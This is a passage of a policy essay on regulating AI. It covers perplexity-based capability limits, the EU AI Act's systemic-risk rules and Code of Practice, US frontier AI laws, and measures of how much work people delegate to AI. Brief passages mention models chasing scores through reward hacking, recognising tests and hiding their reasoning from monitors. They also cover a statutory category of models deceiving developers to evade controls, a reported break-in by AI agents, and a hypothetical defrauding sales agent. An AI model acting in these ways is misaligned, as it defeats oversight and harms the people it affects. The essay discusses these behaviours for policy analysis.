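using natural logarithms. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Testers normally measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

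Pachocki suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a single number, perplexity. Perplexity reflects the result of pretraining rather than the compute used, so a developer who found a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner, which answers part of Hooker's objection.

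On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limiting how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

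Altman and Brockman's OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, starts from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. But Altman and Brockman propose to protect it by limiting how capable a model is relative to people. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people could lose influence to systems that are merely good and cheap enough to replace them.

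### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o3. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. As 机器之心 also reports, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability.

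Companies could also easily game a limit on loss. Small changes to the last part of pretraining can make a model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wanted a worse score on a broad capability index would have to sell a weaker product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up.

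Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which can teach a model to chase scores when graders reward the wrong thing. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, so stronger pretraining may make models better behaved. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also concedes OpenAI's point that models with stronger pretraining may be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would hide it from monitors.

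Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI development, and that it could work as part of a larger set of rules.

Nearly all of this debate, much like the one between Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds, is about which number best measures a model's capability, and the unit of measurement is still the single model.

As an alternative, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a broad capability index and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

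Human involvement can fall while the model stays the same, so tracking that involvement would measure delegation. Kaplan wants this measure for work inside AI companies, because he aims to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. For lending, the equivalent would be the share of credit decisions that a person still reviews, which a supervisor would have to get from the lenders.

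## The EU's "systemic risk": a society-wide term applied to single models

Most of the EU AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". In banking, where the phrase is best known, it means a danger to a whole system, but the Act applies it to single models.

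### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore changes as models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, no matter how many people have come to rely on it. In the lending example, the lenders use models already on sale, which would probably be well behind the frontier by the time delegation reaches 90%.

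The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This is the closest the definition comes to diffuse structural risk, since a gradual loss of human influence would surely harm society as a whole. But reach and social harm only show that a risk is large, and the definition still requires it to be specific to advanced capabilities.

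Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through software firms to the people who use their products. A flaw that makes many lenders refuse the same applicants spreads this way. But an old, cheap model can have such a flaw as easily as a new one, so it is hard to call the risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

The word "specific" can be read strictly, so that a risk counts only if it comes from what the most advanced models can do and others can't, or more loosely, so that older dangers also count if advanced models make them worse. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own, give the looser reading some support. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with both capabilities and reach, and Recital 111 treats a large market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact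 capabilities. The European Commission (2025) leans towards the strict reading in its summary of the rules, which describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models".

### What the term means in finance

EU law already had a different definition of systemic risk. The 2010 regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board after the financial crisis defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the real economy.

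Suppose ten banks each have €5 billion of capital to absorb losses, and each holds €20 billion of the same bonds. One bank needs cash and sells its bonds quickly. The price falls by 10%, so each of the others loses €2 billion, and some of them have to sell too. If the price falls by 25% in all, every bank that still holds the bonds has lost its whole €5 billion. An inspector who checked any one bank beforehand would have found good bonds and reasonable capital, because the danger came from all ten banks owning the same bonds and reacting in the same way.

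Financial regulators label some individual banks "systemically important", based largely on their size, their links to other institutions and how hard they would be to replace. An equivalent label for AI models would depend much more on how many organisations rely on a model, and whether they could manage without it, than on the model's capability.

### How the Commission designates a model

Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also add a model by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the consultancy EY (2025), a developer that notifies the Commission of a highly capable model can argue that the model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

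Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it makes such a decision. Most of the criteria describe the model: its size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and performance, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern adoption. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes when the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

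A model could meet these two criteria without improving, because more firms signed up. Few model-level tools work this way. But, like the user counts Heim and Koessler suggested, the criteria don't show what those firms have stopped checking.

The annex also doesn't explain how to count users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose a method in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. Each company that offers a model to many users would report how many of them sent it more than a set number of requests in a given month, and the authority would add up the reports for each model. The study defines reach as the number of people who interact with the model directly. It excludes people who only receive an automated decision, because otherwise almost every internet user would count towards the reach of every major model.

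This is a sensible way to measure a chatbot's audience, but in lending it leaves out all the applicants. The count can also fall as delegation rises. Suppose each lender has one automated connection to the model, and each loan officer also uses the model while reviewing 500 decisions a year. At the start, 3,800 officers review 95% of the 2 million decisions, so with the 200 connections the model has 4,000 users. By the end, 400 officers review only 10% of the decisions, and the model has 600 users. A regulator watching this number would wrongly conclude that lenders were relying on the model less.

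### Duties after designation

If the Commission designates a model because of its reach, the model's developer has the same testing, reporting and security duties as any other developer in the category. These duties don't apply to the businesses whose registrations led to the designation.

Röttger and colleagues considered whether these duties would help with dangers that come from how many people use a model, mainly bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation may barely influence any one user, but could shift public debate if millions of people use it. They expect these harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but think the harms are almost certainly happening already, through ordinary use of models that needn't be very advanced. Protecting a model from theft doesn't reduce these harms, but most of the other duties are general enough to help, and a developer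 could easily add bias tests to its reports.

Röttger and colleagues also note that using reach could burden more companies and distract from what some people consider the most critical dangers. Regulators would need expertise in social effects as well as in security. The researchers don't settle whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. They exclude labour-market disruption from AI in general, because the Act regulates specific models, and they don't cover the use of models in critical settings such as the financial system.

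A tester can find political bias by questioning a single model, but can't learn that way what share of loans nobody reviews. But the Act requires developers to assess risks from the *use* of their models as well as from their development, which leaves some room for a broader assessment. How broad it must be depends largely on the Code of Practice.

### From six risks to four

The Code gives developers one voluntary way to comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it over about nine months. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text appeared in July 2025.

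| Version | Risks on the main list | Examples of wider risks kept off it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Economic stability, human agency, privacy |
| December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight (including automated AI research), manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Economic stability, human agency, reliance on a few models |
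| March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Discrimination, democratic processes, financial stability |
| July 2025 | The same four | Discrimination, democratic processes, economic security, concentration of power |

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could describe slow dangers that nobody intends. Its dimensions of risk included whether a risk arrives gradually or suddenly and whether anyone drives it, with "no clear actor" as one of the options. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced these dimensions with considerations for choosing which risks to list. Several of them favour listing harms that come quickly or that a few people can cause. Another is whether a model's developer can meaningfully assess the risk. Economy-wide delegation fits all three poorly,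 though it fits others well, such as whether the harm is hard to reverse.

Even so, the second draft came closest to the lending example. Its entry on illegal discrimination mentioned the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems". The draft also listed additional risks that developers had to consider but not necessarily treat as systemic. These included failures caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models", which is systemic risk in the financial sense.

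The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination to an optional list and dropped the references to human agency and to reliance on a few models. It also removed a measure under which developers would have documented how many business users and end-users they had. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, could have used those numbers when designating models. The drafters explained that the Act didn't require this documentation and that companies selling access to their models probably recorded the numbers anyway.

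The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to always assess the four risks on the main list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that they must also look for others. They start from a long list of examples, including economic security and concentration of power, and then examine the nature of each risk. One essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could put concentration of power on its long list, decide that less advanced models contribute to it just as much, and remove it.

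The Code requires developers to gather some information about use. Their reports to the AI Office describe how customers have used a model and are expected to use it, and the Code lists the number of users and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of risk. For the four main risks, however, developers must define risk levels by what the model can do. For other risks, they may use other criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. A developer could use this exception to set a limit on unreviewed decisions, but the Code doesn't require this.

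### The dispute over the shorter list

The drafters said they made the cut because they wanted the list to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires, and because they thought other laws could deal better with the rest. They stressed that they considered many of the risks they had moved serious.

In a statement published with the final text, the experts who led the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said they had written the safety chapter for the 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticized parts of even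 the shortened draft for going beyond the Act and using up limited resources for managing risk.

The most detailed objection is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. CDT argues that a model which qualifies as a systemic risk should have all its large-scale risks assessed, because so many products will depend on it. The code's third draft added the condition that each risk must come from the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT argues that discrimination can meet this condition, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers.

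CDT then examines the laws that were supposed to fill the gap. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses fall mainly on the companies that build and use the finished systems, which can do little about a bias inside a model they bought. Outside assessors would not catch the omission either, because the draft only required them to check the risks that the developer had selected.

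Others had similar complaints. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed the plan for regular updates because they would let companies concentrate on more immediate problems, but it again criticized the choice of risks on the main list.

One survey also suggests that developers could have helped reduce the risks that were dropped. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures against four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, and discrimination. For each danger, at least 62% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would reduce it. These are opinions, and they assume that the audits work as intended.

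The drafters' reading of "specific" is more natural, but CDT has the better argument about gaps in other laws. Being on the main list also has practical effects, since OpenAI's compliance framework covers manipulation largely because the Code does. But the cut mattered less for delegation than for discrimination. If the 200 lenders treated every applicant lawfully, the December entry on illegal discrimination would not have applied to them. The phrases that came closer to describing delegation, about human agency and reliance on a few models, were never on the main list.

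### Rules for the lenders themselves

The drafters were right that lending has its own rules. The Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, regardless of which model it runs on or how that model was trained, but exempts fraud detection. The rule covers assessments of people, not companies, so it applies to the lenders' mortgages and car loans but not to much of their credit to small firms.

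| Part of the tool | Systemic-risk chapter | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One general-purpose model | One AI system with a particular purpose |
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision that can take user numbers into account | The intended use, such as assessing a person's credit |
| Duty-holder | The model's developer | The system's supplier and each lender that uses it |
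| Required act | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Make oversight possible, assign people to it, monitor the system |

The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Each lender is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before first using the system, the lender must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the authorities.

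These duties come much closer to addressing delegation than anything in the chapter on models, but they don't require a person to review each loan. A lender that issues 90% of its decisions without review could comply if a few trained employees monitor the system and can intervene.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further for individuals by restricting decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A lender may still automate a decision if, for example, the contract requires it or the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant can demand that a person review the case. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the restriction to credit scores themselves when lenders rely on them heavily.

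### The position in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had a year to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers after that year, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the guidelines the Commission had published by the end of July 2026, and none of their titles concerns measuring reach. The Commission's guidance on AI agents instead points to a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can decide a designation.

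The schedule for the lenders' rules has been less certain. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in May 2026. In the lending example, delegation rises by 17 percentage points a year, so it would rise by about 23 points during a 16-month delay.

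### Two hundred compliant lenders

The financial supervisor enforces the high-risk rules for regulated lenders. If all the rules applied and every lender followed them, it would receive up to 200 assessments, each describing how one lender uses its system and who oversees it. An official could read them all and estimate what share of the sector's lending goes unreviewed, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do this and sets no threshold for that share. The supervisor's corrective powers under the Act apply to particular systems and the companies that supply or use them.

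The right to ask for a person to review a decision wouldn't change the total much either. If one in every hundred applicants with an unreviewed decision used it, the unreviewed share would fall from 90% to 89.1%. The lenders would have to review 18,000 more cases a year, or 90 each, which is less than a fifth of one loan officer's work at 500 reviews a year.

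## US state laws that define harm as an incident

In the United States, the laws closest to the EU's chapter on general-purpose models come from California, New York and Illinois. All three apply to companies that train very large models, and all three define the harm they are meant to prevent as the result of a single incident. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did not limit harm to a single incident.

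### Four definitions

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines this to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers "mass casualties or at least five hundred million dollars" of damage caused by one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition extends to "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

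Its successor, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

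New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same words (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| Law | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single incident? | Time to report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Not required | 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
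| SB 53 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Required | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Required | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Required | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's legislators considered broader wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a draft of SB 53 that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version lowered that threshold to more than 50 and removed "scheme, or course of conduct".

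Suppose an AI sales agent, working unsupervised, tricks 250,000 people into paying $5,000 each for loans that never arrive. The total loss is $1.25 billion, and the crime is theft by false pretense, which SB 53 lists. Under the draft, this would probably have been one course of conduct. Under the final law, the developer could argue that there were 250,000 incidents of $5,000 each. The lending example fits the definition even less, because nobody in it commits a crime.

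The definition sets the scope of nearly everything else in SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers can leave a danger out of all three if it isn't a "catastrophic risk".

### Why legislators ask for an incident

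An incident makes it easier to show what caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). The state's attorney general says poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The court can ask whether better safeguards would have prevented this attack.

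In the lending example, if one of the four developers refused to sell to lenders, its customers would buy from the other three, and delegation would still reach 90%. The same is true of each developer, so none of the four would count as a cause under the usual test. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" is looser and might cover a company with a quarter of the market, but there would still be no incident for the company to have contributed to.

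Courts have sometimes assigned liability for harms with many contributors. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to hold manufacturers liable in proportion to market share. But each woman had a medical injury she could link to the drug, whereas no particular person has an injury to bring to court when a whole sector loses its trained credit officers.

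Legislators also need someone to hold responsible. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they control what they release. But if 200 lenders each decide to drop human review, the model's developer can't see the whole shift, and no single lender has much effect on it.

Another issue is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. Suppose a state made it illegal to push the share of unreviewed credit decisions above 50%. If the lenders each raised their own unreviewed share from 5% to 90%, one at a time, each would add 0.425 percentage points to the sector's share. The 106th lender would break the law by doing what the previous 105 had done legally, perhaps without knowing how many had switched.

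Finally, a state has to be able to prove that a company broke the rules. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Most violations, such as a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the company's own framework, are easy to document. It would be much harder to prove that AI lending had damaged a district's economy, because economists could argue for years about how much of the decline came from unreviewed refusals and how much from interest rates or a closed factory.

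These are good reasons not to make companies liable for a slow, shared harm, but a state could still collect information about it. For example, it could require each lender to report its unreviewed share every quarter. A missing report would be easy to prove, and nobody would have to show that the lender had caused damage.

### What would count as a reportable incident?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York allow only 72 hours. All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

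There are four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, caused either by a developer losing control of a model or by someone gaining unauthorized access to its weights. The third is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

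Nothing in the lending example fits any of these. The model weights are secure, the models do what the lenders want, and nobody is deceiving the developers. The wrongful refusals don't qualify as a catastrophic risk either. If 2% of the 1.8 million unreviewed decisions each year are wrongful refusals that cost the applicant $5,000, the annual cost is $180 million. The total would pass $1 billion in the sixth year, but no single refusal would come close. Being refused a loan probably isn't "damage to, or loss of, property" either. A collapse in the lenders' own share prices wouldn't count, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity.

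Even a sudden disaster might not qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53. Suppose a faulty update makes the same model approve thousands of worthless loans at 50 lenders in one morning, and the lenders lose $2 billion. The loss has a date, a cause and an identifiable developer. But approving a bad loan isn't theft or a cyberattack, and a model that makes a mistake hasn't necessarily evaded anyone's control, so the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

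The developer would have to report if an unsupervised lending agent stole more than $1 billion from customers' accounts in a single incident. The lack of supervision would matter in that case because the agent had committed a crime, but it wouldn't require a report by itself.

The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline matters when a model is attacking computers, but not for the lenders. At 17 percentage points a year, delegation rises by about 0.7 points in 15 days and 0.14 points in 72 hours. The problem is that the lenders' delegation never triggers either deadline.

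Members of the public, such as a worried loan officer, can also report incidents to California's emergency office. But the report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the office doesn't have to review it.

SB 1047 would have produced more warnings about individual models. Its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The deadline for reporting was 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. During work on SB 53, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This makes SB 53 less useful for learning from near misses, which are often the least harmful way to discover a danger.

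New York has an unusual advantage because its RAISE Act office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises many of the state's banks and lenders. The Act does not let the office ask lenders how many decisions they have stopped reviewing, but other department staff already examine lenders for other reasons.

Governments have started to discuss sharing such reports internationally. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which promises outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. An alert system for incidents would also produce no alerts about the lenders.

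### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, while a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous. He feared that this approach would give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed, however, that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

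If this is right, it is a strong argument for monitoring the lenders, who use AI for decisions that greatly affect applicants.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also regulates developers based on training compute. MultiState (2025) describes the law as unusual because it targets the developers of AI models instead of the "deployers". In the veto message, "deploy" refers to using AI in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank, whereas in SB 53 it means making a model available to someone else. Under SB 53's definition, a developer has finished deploying a model before a lender decides whether to check the model's recommendations.

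SB 53 does more to address Newsom's worry about holding back innovation. It replaced SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models with mostly disclosure duties, and it dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The Assembly committee records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

California's legislature acknowledged that smaller models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list doesn't include "catastrophic risk", so the review could change which companies the law covers without reconsidering whether harm has to come from a single incident.

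Newsom then called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely followed it. Illinois added independent annual audits of whether a developer follows the law's requirements, but these won't cover how the developer's customers use AI.

It seems unlikely, then, that the focus on models was Newsom's decisive objection. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed SB 7, a bill about a high-risk use of AI. It would have stopped employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire workers. In his 2024 veto message, though, he cited more than a dozen other AI bills he had just signed, so he could say that California was dealing with particular uses in other laws.

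### Rules for automated decisions and lost jobs

The best defence of the three state laws is that legislators wrote them for biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, and never meant them to govern the labour market or routine automation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which concentrate on matters such as bias and discrimination. Leaving out subjects such as car loans isn't a defect in a law written to prevent catastrophes, but it does leave a gap that other state laws may or may not fill.

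California's privacy regulator has come closest to regulating delegation. Its regulations on automated decision-making cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it rather than click "approve" on every recommendation, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is very close to a test for delegation itself, and a business can meet it without changing its model.

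A business that crosses that threshold must tell people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, so most of the mortgages and car loans in the example would fall outside the rules. For other businesses, the rules protect people individually but don't limit the share of decisions that a whole sector automates.

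In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broader law that covered important decisions, such as lending, and put duties on both AI developers and the businesses using AI. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026 to leave time for changes.

California keeps something like a register of delegation for its own government, though no equivalent list covers the 200 lenders. Existing law, which SB 53 summarizes, requires the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. Officials could use such a list to see which decisions they had handed over across many agencies, but it wouldn't necessarily show how many of those decisions a person still checks.

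Illinois's SB 315 reserves the regulation of AI to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A city that wanted to count unreviewed AI decisions by local employers or lenders might therefore need the state's permission, even though the state's law doesn't count them.

New York requires large employers to warn the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether automation, including AI, is a reason for it. The answers could link job losses to AI without anyone testing a model. But employers have to be willing to name AI as a reason, and the duty to give notice generally applies only when at least 25 people at one site lose their jobs within a short period.

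In the lending example, the number of loan officers reviewing decisions falls from 3,800 to 400 over five years. If the cuts are spread evenly over 200 lenders, each lender loses 17 officers. Even if every lender were in New York and dismissed all 17 on the same day, the sector could lose 3,400 loan officers without any lender having to fill in the form.

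## Measuring delegation as it happens: usage data, field studies and labour statistics

A smaller body of work studies how people use AI, rather than the models or the companies that train them. It looks at which tasks people hand over, how much of the AI's work they check and what happens to jobs. AI companies do much of this research on their own customers and choose what to publish.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

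Anthropic has published its Economic Index since early 2025. An AI model, rather than a researcher, reads a sample of conversations with Claude, matches each one to a task from a US database of occupations, and labels it as automation or augmentation. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if Claude does the task with little or no input from the user. This includes both single instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which a user might ask Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together.

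| Data or edition | Claude.ai, the chat product | API, through which firms connect their own software |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 43% automation, 57% augmentation | Not covered |
| September 2025 edition | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| November 2025 data | 52% augmentation | Automation still dominant |
| February 2026 data | 53% augmentation | Automation down sharply |

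The first row comes from Handa, Tamkin and others' study of more than 4 million conversations, as given in an online summary of Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). Anthropic added API usage to the data in September 2025. Appel and colleagues reported in January 2026 that augmentation was back above half in the chat product. The February figures come from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

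In the chat product, the split has stayed within a few points of even. The API figure changed much more, but PPC Land attributes its fall to a change in how workflows are classified. If a law had tied a duty to that figure, the duty could have lapsed because of a change in labelling.

Many users have moved from chat to products such as Claude Code. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic says that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out by itself in these products. The main text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, but it rates sessions from 1 to 5 by how much Claude was left to decide.

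Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on this scale than the chat products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people handing over the same kinds of work more completely. For blog posts, the median chat conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. This is good evidence that the product around a model can change how much people delegate by a lot, even when the model is much the same.

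Anthropic also linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they were as likely as anyone else to say they were learning. Anthropic acknowledges that people's own reports can't rule out a loss of skill. The sample is also unrepresentative, since about 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women.

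The bigger difficulty is that automation, as Anthropic defines it, isn't the same as delegation. If a lawyer asks Claude to translate a contract and then checks every line, the conversation counts as automation even though the lawyer has delegated nothing. A manager who discusses a hiring decision with Claude for an hour and then does whatever it suggested has delegated the decision, but that conversation counts as augmentation. The label describes how someone used Claude, while any review of the result usually happens afterwards.

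Anthropic has made one attempt to measure usage against a total, which it calls "observed exposure". This is the share of an occupation's tasks that already appear in Claude's traffic, and Anthropic compares it with the share a language model could do in theory. The theoretical share is 94% for computing and mathematical jobs and 90% for office and administrative ones. Observed exposure shows how many kinds of task people have tried to hand over, but not what fraction of the world's invoices or loan applications AI now handles.

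### What Anthropic found among its own staff

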